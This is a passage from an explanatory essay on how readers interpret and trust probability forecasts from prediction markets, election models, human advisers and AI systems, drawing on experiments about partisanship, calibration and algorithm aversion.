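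A ticker partly avoids this problem because viewers see the number again the next day. Nobody has tested whether this repetition keeps people's estimates close to the forecast or makes them stop noticing it.

Attention limits the effect outside experiments. In one economic model, households take their expectations from news reports of professional forecasts but look at those reports only now and then, so the average household's view is always somewhat out of date. If a random quarter of households caught up every three months, nearly a third would still hold a view more than a year old.

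Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, in *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, used a daily survey of American households to follow the effect of the Federal Reserve's announcement that it would aim for 2% inflation on average over time, making up for periods below the target. The minority who said they had heard news about monetary policy grew very slightly, and the increase faded within a few days. People who had heard the news were no more likely than others to identify the new strategy correctly. A forecast such as "35% chance of recession" is easier to understand than a change of policy, but a number in a data panel is far less prominent than an announcement that dominates the financial pages, so most people may not notice it.

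### When people want a particular answer

Most voters want a particular candidate to win, whereas few people have a preferred inflation rate. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020), in *Political Polarization and Expected Economic Outcomes*, surveyed more than 5,000 people two weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. Among Democrats, 87% expected Joe Biden to win, and among Republicans, 84% expected Donald Trump to win. More than a fifth of Republicans gave Trump a 100% chance of winning, and almost 15% of Democrats gave Biden the same chance. People who followed the election most closely held the most extreme views.

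The researchers then told randomly chosen groups about a recent poll. One group read that Fox News had reported a Biden lead of 53 to 43, and others read that MSNBC or ABC had reported a lead of 54 to 42. Republicans and Democrats hardly changed their estimates, whichever channel had reported the poll. People who belonged to neither party, or who were less sure to begin with, changed theirs considerably more.

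A fifth group saw the ABC poll with an explanation that the 12-point lead might be as large as 19 or as small as 5. This moved people further, towards 50%, and the researchers suggest that news reports should stress the uncertainty in polls.

Their advice would bring the parties closer together, which matters for Mansour's hope that shared numbers will depolarise the conversation, but it probably wouldn't make people more accurate. Biden was ahead across the whole range, from 5 points to 19, so a Democrat who had given him a 74% chance, the average among Democrats, had no good reason to go lower. Biden won the national vote by about 4.5 points, just outside the range. People seem to have taken the mention of uncertainty to mean that the race was close. If two partisans both move to 50%, they agree, but one of them may have become less accurate.

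The wording of the question affected participants' answers more than the polls did. The researchers asked half the participants for Trump's chance of winning and the other half for Biden's. Republicans asked about Trump gave him a 76% chance, but the answers of those asked about Biden implied only 53.5% for Trump. Democrats asked about Biden gave him 74%, while the answers of those asked about Trump implied 61% for Biden. A survey that asked about only one candidate could therefore make a party look far more or less confident than a survey that asked about the other.

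These participants saw polls and had to work out each candidate's chances themselves. A Republican could accept that the polls showed Trump trailing by 12 points and still believe they were wrong. It is harder to accept an expert's opinion about who will win while believing the opposite.

On 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election, Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues tested whether an expert's opinion changes readers' forecasts (*Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, 2025). Participants estimated Trump's chance of winning, read the opinion and estimated his chance again. In one experiment the expert was Nate Silver, who suggested that Trump would win, and in the other it was the historian Allan Lichtman, who expected him to lose. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the opinion in the *New York Times* or on the Fox News website.

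They measured the change in the odds because a one-point change in probability means more near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 1:1 to 3:2. Going from 80% to 90% multiplies them by 2.25, from 4:1 to 9:1, so someone who makes the second change has treated the evidence as much stronger.

Silver's view moved Republicans most when it came from the *New York Times*, and Lichtman's moved Democrats most when it came from Fox. The researchers conclude that surprise mattered more than trust in the outlet. A newspaper with a liberal reputation seems to have little reason to flatter Trump, so readers give more weight to a prediction in his favour when it appears there. Republicans resisted Lichtman's view more than Democrats resisted Silver's.

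The explanation is plausible but partly circular, since the researchers also use the size of a person's change to measure how surprising that person found the evidence. The largest changes also came from people reading good news about their own candidate, so pleasure at the forecast could have added to surprise at the outlet. Partisans who read bad news from an outlet they distrusted had less reason to change their minds, and nobody should expect surprise alone to persuade them.

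Each expert also named a likely winner but gave readers no probability to adopt. A 60% chance for the other side's candidate is a milder claim than a prediction that he will win, and may surprise people less. Still, the result suggests that it matters which network shows an unwelcome number. Fox News keeps Kalshi's prices out of its election coverage, though a price favouring a Democrat might be more persuasive there than on CNN.

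### Do readers get better at judging other events?

The discussion so far covers only events that someone has forecast. If readers also became better at judging probabilities on their own, publishing forecasts could help well beyond the questions that markets and models cover.

Researchers have mostly tried to teach calibration directly, usually by combining expert instruction with feedback on each person's own record, often over several sessions. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recounts that simpler methods, such as telling people after every question whether they were right or rewarding them with a scoring rule like the Brier score, do not improve calibration.

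A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose someone gives ten events a 90% chance each and seven happen. They are probably overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly about 7% of the time. To notice even this much, people have to write their forecasts down and group them by probability, which few do with everyday opinions.

Volunteers in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments stated their own probabilities, revised them as news came in and received Brier scores. Untrained people working alone scored worse than participants overall, but the overall group included teams and superforecasters, so the gap is weak evidence of how much anyone learned. The results are good evidence that people can forecast well when they work at it, but we can't infer much from them about people who only read forecasts.

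The blood-cell experiment of November 2026 tested something much closer to reading. The 300 novices first judged 100 cells, seeing the correct answer each time. They then judged another 100, and after each judgment they saw a prediction from an AI system that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new cells alone, without feedback.

Three groups of 100 saw the same predictions in different forms. One saw the system's original probabilities, which were far too cautious given its accuracy. The second saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match the system's accuracy, and more than 80% of these were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only the labels "blast" or "non-blast".

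| What the group saw | Calibration error of the display | Group's calibration error before | Group's calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Corrected probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | Essentially unchanged |
| Labels only | No probabilities | 0.067 | Essentially unchanged |

Only the cautious probabilities helped. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve that Le used for market prices. On that curve, when people in this group said 90%, the cell was a blast about 68% of the time before they saw the AI's predictions and about 77% of the time afterwards, so they were still overconfident, but less so. Their Brier score fell from about 0.255 to 0.223, which is better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

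The corrected probabilities were better forecasts but a poor guide to how confident beginners should be. A 97% forecast can be justified for a system that is right 94% of the time, but not for a novice who is right 70% of the time. Novices in this group were already overconfident, and the display showed them more confident forecasts. The researchers cite a 2025 experiment in which people who worked with an AI system drifted towards its average level of confidence, and the overconfident majority became worse calibrated.

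People did not clearly learn from the cautious display which cells deserved more confidence. Resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to different cases, rose by 0.010 in that group, but the researchers couldn't distinguish this increase from the smaller changes in the other two groups. All three groups became better at classifying cells, by about three to four percentage points.

The researchers also applied a mathematical correction that could undo a general shift in people's answers towards 50%. After the correction, the people who had seen probabilities showed no more improvement than those who had seen labels. This again suggests that the novices became less sure in general without learning when to be sure.

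This is transfer in the limited sense that people judged new images better without help, but the experiment was very different from reading the news. Participants stated their own probability before they saw each prediction, whereas newspaper readers usually see the number first and never state their own. Participants saw 100 predictions about the same kind of object in a session that typically lasted 48 minutes. They knew that half of the cells were blasts, and they took the test immediately afterward. The researchers didn't measure whether the improvement lasted until the next day or carried over to any other task.

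General caution also does not always help news readers, because events in the news deserve very different levels of confidence. A reader who has watched many close Senate races may learn to avoid extreme answers, and then underestimate the chance of an interest-rate decision that is almost certain. But in the experiment, nearly everyone was too certain about the same kind of question, so moving every answer towards 50% was bound to help.

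Political market prices resemble the cautious display in that they are too close to 50%, so a person who saw hundreds of them might become less certain about politics. The people who most need to become less certain include the fifth of Republicans and the seventh of Democrats who gave their candidates a 100% chance in 2020, but strong partisans hardly responded when they saw the polls.

A newsroom could test this cheaply. Each week it could ask readers for their own probabilities on a few questions before showing them the published ones, and later ask about events for which it publishes no number. Answering first would give readers the practice that the novices had. Once the events were over, the answers would supply much of the data for the missing experiment.

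## What happens to trust when a forecast seems to have been wrong?

Readers who use forecasts will sometimes see the unlikely outcome happen. Events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, yet when one does, many people say the forecast was wrong. If they then ignore the source, they lose the benefit of its later forecasts.

The best-known case is the 2016 presidential election. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning, which left a 29% chance that she would lose. Her defeat still led to widespread distrust of election forecasts, as Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024) note in *In Dice We Trust*.

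### Which forecasts of 2016 were defensible?

*Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (Gelman, 2024) compares three forecasts. FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance, the *New York Times* gave him 15%, and others gave Clinton 99%, leaving Trump 1%. Trump's win was twice as likely under the first forecast as under the second, which is weak evidence for the first. It was thirty times as likely under the first as under the third, which is strong evidence. A reader who found all three equally credible before the election should have given them weights of about 65%, 33% and 2% after it.

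Gelman thinks it could take hundreds of years of elections to tell reasonable forecasters apart. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the underdog wins 30% of presidential elections, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 15%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.0225 on average, and that lead would take about 150 elections, or 600 years, to reach two standard errors. But a forecaster who always said 1% would lose all credibility after an upset or two.

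Some loss of trust after a miss is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster's 70% favourites win either 70% of the time or only half the time, and considers the two equally likely. The reader's confidence that the 70% rate is right should rise from 50% to 58% if the next such favourite wins, and fall to 38% if it loses.

### What people reward after the event

People often judge a forecast more by the outcome it seemed to point towards than by its probability. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen described an early demonstration in a lecture (Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*). One economist said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of people thought the second economist had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked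 which economist had been more right, and two-thirds chose the first.

People who judged the first economist more accurate were wrong by the Brier score, on which lower is better. If the first economist's "possible" meant 40% and the second's "not quite certain" meant 70%, then, since the event happened, the first would score 0.36 and the second 0.09. But "possible" draws attention to the event happening, while "not quite certain" draws attention to it not happening.

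Numerical forecasts don't fully avoid this problem. *The boundary effect*, a paper on how people judge predictions afterwards, suggests that when an event happens, a 60% forecast may seem to have been on the right track but too low. A vaguer forecast of "at least a 50% chance" might impress people more.

Collins and Mandel also measured how an adviser's credibility changes when a forecast seems to have been wrong. They asked 258 people to imagine following a financial adviser's forecast about one stock, then told them how the stock had done. The adviser's credibility averaged 6.97 when the more likely outcome happened and 3.92 when the less likely one did, a drop of about one and a half standard deviations. Some of the advisers had said "about a 70% chance", and even when a perfectly calibrated adviser says that, the less likely outcome will happen three times in ten. But the participants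 had only one forecast to judge by, and had just imagined losing money because of it.

When something forecast as unlikely happened anyway, advisers who had given the chance as a number kept more credibility than those who had used words, by about one standard deviation. The researchers argue that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, whereas "a 20% chance" still mentions a chance of success. If so, the number protected advisers by making their advice less clear, and people need not have understood that 20% events happen one time in five.

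### Do people prefer bold forecasters?

Keren and Teigen (2001) described a preference for definite predictions, in which lay people tend to think a forecaster who says 90% is better than one who says 70%. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested a related idea in three experiments. College students compared two fictional advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident.

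According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two advisers each judged 24 stocks, and both were right about the same number. Two-thirds of the students would have hired the overconfident one. In the third experiment, the students also thought the overconfident adviser had been right more often. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, meaning that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

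To see what the students overlooked, suppose that both advisers expected every stock to rise and 17 of the 24 did. An adviser who said 70% each time would have a Brier score of 0.207. One who said 95% each time would score 0.265, which is worse than saying 50% each time. A client who buys every stock that is more likely than not to rise would buy the same stocks with either adviser, but a client who invests more when the forecast probability is higher would lose more by trusting the overconfident adviser.

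Some evidence also suggests that people accept uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. People preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but they didn't dislike advice that gave a range or a numerical probability, or that called one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the exception was that people disliked confident-seeming advisers who added "probably".

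The same researchers then tested whether people follow such advice when money is at stake, in 12 studies with 17,615 people (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023). Most participants predicted scores in upcoming sports games, then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. For an American football game, one group might read that the model expected 45 points in total, while another also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, people then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the one they had been shown for a bonus.

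In all but one study, people leaned towards the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a range helps people notice when their own guess is unreasonable. It didn't matter whether people had seen the adviser's past results. But participants in the sports studies made their choices before the games, so these results can't show whether a range preserves trust in an adviser after a bad miss.

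Both sets of findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that admitted uncertainty with advice that didn't, whereas Price and Stone compared two advisers who both gave probabilities. An audience can welcome probabilities and still be more impressed by 90% than by 70%. So editors have little reason to fear printing a probability, but they may feel some pressure to print an extreme one.

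More recently, INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) similarly reported that people care more about the chance of being exactly right than about keeping errors small. A forecast of a yes-or-no event can be exactly right only if it gives a probability of 0% or 100%. If the preference for being exactly right extends to probabilities, it favours forecasts that express certainty.

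### False alarms

Weather warnings raise the same problem more often. In the road-salting task described earlier, telling a town to salt on a night with a 20% chance of freezing is good advice, although the roads will stay clear four times out of five. A good warning system gives many false alarms, and people who have seen many may stop listening, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn varied how often advice to salt roads turned out to be unnecessary. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but also when they were very rare, presumably because a system that seldom gives a false alarm misses more real freezes. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice.

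This makes sense because people who see a probability know in advance that a false alarm is possible. Someone who reads "salt the roads" and wakes to dry roads has less reason to feel misled if the forecast also said "20% chance of freezing." In their 2012 experiments, Joslyn and LeClerc had already found that people trusted forecasts more when they included the probability, and that forecast errors then did less harm. They later found that people also trusted climate projections more when scientists added a 90% confidence interval.

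*The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes a weather-map study in which forecasts with ranges led people to take better precautions and did not reduce trust. But the study measured trust only loosely, by asking whether people would use the same type of forecast again.

### Trust over several elections

For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website that forecast the governors' races in the 2022 midterms. They recruited 1,327 people in 15 states and surveyed them before they saw the site, when they viewed the forecast for their own state, and after the results. The last survey had 884 participants.

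The forecasts were right about the winner in 14 of the 15 states. Where they were right, people's trust in the forecast's accuracy and reliability rose by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In Nevada, where the favourite lost, trust was 0.28 points lower than the researchers estimated it would have been after a correct forecast. That is a fairly small difference, but it comes from a single state and from a website with no established reputation.

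Participants also explained their trust in their own words. After the election, 343 of 905 responses said the forecast had matched the result. Only eight considered the probability of winning, and 15 said they would need to see more elections before trusting the forecast.

*In Dice We Trust* reports three experiments in which 498 people recruited from swing states each followed ten simulated presidential elections between a Democrat called Davis and a Republican called Roberts. The forecasts gave Davis chances between 5% and 94%. The underdogs' chances added up to about 2.5 expected upsets, and everyone saw two, so the forecasts were about as reliable as their numbers implied.

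After each result, people rated the forecast's accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness, then chose a website to use for the next election. The websites presented the same forecasts in four ways: a text summary, 100 dots representing 100 possible outcomes, shaded ranges, and balls falling through a board of pegs.

The average trust rating stayed at about 5 out of 7 across the ten elections, but incorrect forecasts did reduce trust somewhat. On the website with shaded ranges, for example, the rating was 0.34 points higher after a correct forecast than after an incorrect one. People were also more likely to choose a website again if its forecast had been right or had favoured their own candidate. By the last election of the largest experiment, 44% chose the text, 37% the dots and 18% the shaded ranges.

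About 22% of the participants said they had chosen a website for its accuracy. All the websites were based on the same forecasts, so none was more accurate than the others. These participants had chosen a website because it was on screen when the favourite won.

One way the researchers tried to protect trust was to mark the actual result on the forecast after the election, so that an upset appeared as one of the 100 dots. This made little difference on average and sometimes lowered ratings, perhaps because it reminded people of the "mistake". The study's voting game paid people only when their candidate won, so they had little reason to care whether an upset had been within the forecast's range.

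The other was to make forecasts look less certain than the model's output, on the theory that people mentally push probabilities towards 0% or 100%. For text and dots, the researchers roughly doubled the spread of possible outcomes, which turns an 85% chance into about 70%. The dot chart's rating rose by only 0.16 points, and anyone who took the 70% literally would be 15 points too low. The theory also may not hold for typical news readers. In the Senate experiment by Westwood and colleagues, people who saw an 87% chance gave an average answer of 70%, which was already too low.

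The experiment took about 20 minutes, and participants could switch websites but couldn't stop reading forecasts. So it can't show how many people would give up on forecasts altogether after an upset.

### Why publishers might drift towards extreme numbers

Suppose an audience gives forecasters credit in proportion to how far their forecast was from 50% when the favourite wins, and takes away the same amount when the favourite loses. If the favourite's real chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected credit is proportional to

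$$(2p - 1)(q - 0.5)$$

When a forecaster's true belief p is above 50%, the expected credit keeps rising as the stated forecast q rises, so a forecaster who believes 70% would expect the most credit by saying 100%.

The Brier score removes this incentive by penalizing confident misses more heavily. Compared with answering 50%, a 99% forecast improves the score by 0.25 if the favourite wins and worsens it by 0.73 if the favourite loses. For trust to work the same way, audiences would have to lose about three times as much trust after a miss at 99% as they gain after a hit. The experiments suggest that many people look mainly at whether the favourite won, and after 2016 even the 71% forecast was blamed.

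In *forecast displays that emphasize uncertainty*, a post on Gelman's blog, Hullman (2021) suggests that the demand for quick answers explains part of the appeal of election forecasts. She praises *The Economist* for showing ranges of plausible results for the 2021 German election without the probabilities of winning. Few publishers may want to drop those probabilities, which readers look for first.

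Publishers with partisan audiences may also be tempted to favour their readers' candidate. Before the 2022 midterms, the most common reason participants gave for trusting a forecast was that it agreed with what they already believed. However, *In Dice We Trust* found that the advantage of forecasting a win for someone's own candidate was inconsistent and sometimes disappeared.

A newsroom can't change market prices, but it can choose which contracts to show and how to describe them. An editor who wanted to avoid embarrassing misses could fill a ticker with contracts at 95 cents. Viewers might then learn very little from the ticker, even if it were perfectly calibrated.

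Publishers have shown little sign so far of drifting in this direction. Political market prices tend to be too close to 50%, and the best-known forecasts of the 2026 Senate result ranged from about even to 82%.

### Would public track records fix it?

If someone scored every forecaster in public, overconfident ones should eventually lose their audience. Earlier research partly supports this. Gaertig and Simmons note in their review of the evidence that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones mainly when they can't easily check who was right.

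Scoring forecasts works best when events are frequent. If a newsroom's 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, about 35 independent events are enough for the gap to reach two standard errors. A daily ticker could cover that many within months. For presidential elections, Gelman thinks track records can only weed out extremely overconfident forecasts, such as the one that gave Clinton a 99% chance. That would still be useful, because those forecasts do the most harm to readers who believe them.

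A scoreboard of hit rates, the kind of figure Polymarket advertised, would not discourage exaggeration, because a 70% forecast and a 99% forecast count the same.

Readers may never look at the scores. FiveThirtyEight put its calibration record on a separate page. The researchers' partial records from the 2022 midterm website suggest that more than 60% of participants may not have scrolled down to the explanation of how the forecasts worked.

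Scores could still influence forecasters because they compete with one another. Morris publicises his Brier scores against Kalshi's, and the *New York Times* scored markets and models on the same races, so an overconfident modeller risks scoring worse than competitors even if readers never notice. This pressure is weaker for television presenters, because nobody scores the way they describe the odds.

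## Do people trust an AI's probability too much or too little?

An AI system can give a probability for almost any question in the news, including the many that no prediction market covers. The best systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but ordinary chatbots do worse. Readers can therefore end up with less accurate beliefs than they could have, either by ignoring a good system's forecast or by accepting a poor chatbot's. Engineers and psychologists studied this problem with autopilots, factory controls and simple statistical formulas decades before language models existed.

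### Trust that matches a machine's ability

In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be let down. Reliance is behavior, and trust doesn't always lead to it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a reader may trust a forecast but forget it by the next day.

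Trusting automation too much or too little can have bad consequences. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on its automatic navigation. When it malfunctioned, they failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators relied on automation too little, refusing to use controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See describe trust using terms statisticians apply to forecasts. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and it has good resolution when it rises and falls with the machine's ability. Suppose a reader places the same moderate trust in a specialised AI's forecast of next month's interest-rate decision and in a free chatbot's estimate of the chance of a stock-market crash by 2035. That trust might be right on average, but would be too low for the specialised system and too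 high for the chatbot.

### Why people abandon a better forecaster

The best-known evidence that people trust machines too little comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people. Each study compared human forecasts with those of a statistical model. In one, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They read a few facts about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. The model used the same facts.

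Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they had done. Others saw the model's results, both sets, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The model's forecasts were off by about 22 percentile points on average and the participants' by about 27, so choosing the model would have earned more.

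People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had just watched it outperform them. Their confidence in the model was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. The pattern was the same in the largest study, where people's errors were almost twice the size of the model's.

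An AI forecaster may therefore lose its audience faster than a pundit who makes the same mistakes. But the model in these studies gave a single best guess, so everyone could see how far off it was. People can't see the error in a probability that way, although many consider the forecast wrong when the less likely outcome happens.

### Why people also prefer an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice labeled as coming from either other people or an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice and made a second estimate. The researchers measured what share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice each person closed, which is the *w* in the earlier formula for readers who see a forecast.

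| What people estimated | Share of the gap closed, human label | Share of the gap closed, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 30% | 45% |
| Songs' positions in the next chart | 21% | 37% |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 26% | 38% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected people to prefer human advice.

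In another experiment, people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, but they also underused it much more. The human advice was one randomly chosen person's estimate, while the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. Moving halfway toward one stranger's estimate is usually best, but the algorithm's advice warranted moving almost all the way. People moved 24% of the way toward the stranger's estimate and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's.

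In one experiment, 301 people recruited online and 70 American national security professionals estimated the probabilities of news events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. Members of the public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave the advice little weight however it was labelled, and Logg and colleagues conclude that this hurt their accuracy.

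The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because it rests on three events. The advice put their chances at 20%, 12% and 54%, and the last two happened. Its average Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Even so, the professionals may well have been wrong to ignore good forecasters.

### What separates the two findings

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the 2019 experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model make a mistake either preferred it or had no clear preference. Preference for the model was much lower among people who had seen its results.

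People are also less willing to choose a model over their own judgment than over someone else's. Logg and colleagues reran one of the 2015 tasks without showing participants any past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the model, but only 66% did when it was their own.

The 2015 studies also made people choose a single forecaster for all their answers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. News readers can always adjust a forecast in their heads, so the 2015 studies probably exaggerate how completely readers would reject an AI's number.

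People's trust in an AI's forecast also depends on whose forecast it is compared with. The human advice in the 2019 experiments mostly came from ordinary participants. In earlier studies that *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites, people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms'. People might therefore trust a 68% forecast from an AI more than the same forecast from a stranger, but less than one from a famous pollster.

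Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how readers respond to the same 68% when it comes from a prediction market, a panel of forecasters or an AI system. The 2019 results are an uncertain guide because people may think of different things when they read "algorithm" and "AI". When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, the most common answers described equations or calculations. A reader today may think of a chatbot that once confidently gave them a wrong answer, which would put them in the position of the 2015 participants who had seen the model fail.

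### Does better calibration earn more trust?

If readers could tell when probabilities were reliable, they would trust better-calibrated forecasts more. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay loans. Each person saw 20 cases from one version of a system. In the rain study, participants imagined planning an outdoor activity, said how likely they were to cancel it and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan study, they played a bank officer and could revise their decision after seeing the prediction. Everyone also rated their trust in the system.

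One version showed a neural network's original probabilities, which were off by an average of about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans. A corrected version cut both errors to less than 1 point. Trust ratings for the two versions did not differ detectably, and people's choices followed the corrected numbers about as closely as the original ones. People did notice when the outcomes had nothing to do with the forecasts, and they gave that version the lowest trust ratings.

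So participants could tell a useless forecast from a useful one, but not a well-calibrated forecast from a somewhat miscalibrated one. This is expected, since it takes roughly a hundred events to detect a ten-point error and they saw twenty. Readers of a news site will rarely do better without a published track record. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which an AI's stated and observed accuracy affected trust much more than the confidence it displayed with each prediction.

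The researchers did find one change that made people's choices follow the numbers more closely. According to prospect theory, an influential account of how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. In the version the researchers used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. They therefore exaggerated the calibrated probabilities to cancel this effect, so an 80% chance appeared as roughly 90%. In both studies, the exaggerated numbers had a significantly stronger link with people's choices than the calibrated ones.

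A newsroom shouldn't exaggerate its probabilities this way. The researchers measured how closely people's choices followed the numbers but did not report whether those choices turned out better. If the honest number is 80%, someone who takes a displayed 90% literally, perhaps to place a bet, adds (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.01 to their expected squared error. Exaggeration would also damage the publisher's calibration record, which is the best reason to trust its forecasts.

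### Picking up a machine's confidence

Seeing an AI's confidence may also change how confident people are in their own judgments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to judge from facts such as age, occupation and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person judged 40 cases alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 alone again, rating their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%. Without help, participants were right 64% of the time.

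While participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's 80%, and some of that shift remained after the AI was gone. The shift appeared whether they used the AI as an adviser, worked with it as a partner or only watched it decide. The last case matters for news readers because they mostly just watch.

For about three-quarters of the participants, moving towards the AI's confidence worsened their calibration, because they were already overconfident and the AI was more confident still. The AI was accurate enough to justify that confidence, but they were not. The novices in the blood-cell experiment, who improved only after seeing overly cautious probabilities, had the same problem.

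Immediate feedback weakened the effect. When people learned after every case whether they had been right, the researchers could no longer detect the shift once the AI was removed. News readers usually wait weeks or months for an outcome, so they resemble the group without feedback. However, every participant worked with the AI at some point, so practice alone could explain part of the change. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice would not obviously cause.

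The same experiment suggests that people relied on the AI too little. When it acted as an adviser, people's first answers disagreed with it in roughly 31% of cases, and they switched to its answer in about three-fifths of those. In a yes-or-no task, one side is right whenever the two disagree. If the AI was right 80% of the time and people 64%, the 16-point difference comes entirely from the disagreements, so the AI must have been right in about three-quarters of them. Most people would have done better to switch every time, unless they could tell which of the AI's answers were wrong.

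### Judging a language model by its prose

A language model can also give its forecast as a paragraph of reasoning, and readers then have to judge from the prose how much to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of judgment by showing 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions, and asking how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers could compute each model's own probability for its answer, which the participants never saw.

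People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, they had more confidence in the correct answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that was missing from the explanations.

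Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. In an analysis of only the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people's judgments of the model's accuracy improved considerably, but their own answers to the questions did not.

Today's models answer such questions far more accurately, so people may overestimate them less. The effect of an explanation's length probably depends more on readers than on models, and AI forecasts now come with long explanations. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a specialised system how likely it was that Americans' rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with four main reasons and 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8.

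Alexander then checked the answer against a rival company's system, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10%. Few newspaper readers would do this. The agreement is reassuring, but the three forecasters may have relied on much the same published material and so could share the same mistake. Based on the findings of Steyvers and colleagues, the long explanation would probably make a reader more confident in the 7%, whether or not it was a good forecast.

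A newsroom that publishes a model's stated confidence should first compare it with how often the model has been right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that people answered 66% of its questions correctly and thought they had got 70% right, while every model tested was more confident than the people were.

### When people forecast with an AI's help

*AI-Augmented Predictions*, described earlier, is the best-known test of AI help for human forecasters. Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and three colleagues ran the experiment in November 2023 with 991 people. It tested two assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo, one that reasoned like a superforecaster and one that the researchers had told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. Both assistants improved people's forecasts by about the same amount.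 Compared with the control group, errors were 24% lower with the superforecaster assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one.

It seems odd that a deliberately bad assistant helped people. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, its answer was almost six times too high. Its answers to all six questions were further from the truth than the other assistant's.

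The kind of question probably explains much of the result. All six questions were about quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on a given day or the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Few people know even roughly how large these are, so an adviser who is wrong by half can still help someone who would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred. When the question asks for a probability, someone with no idea can say 50% and be at most 50 points off, and an overconfident adviser could easily make that person's answer worse.

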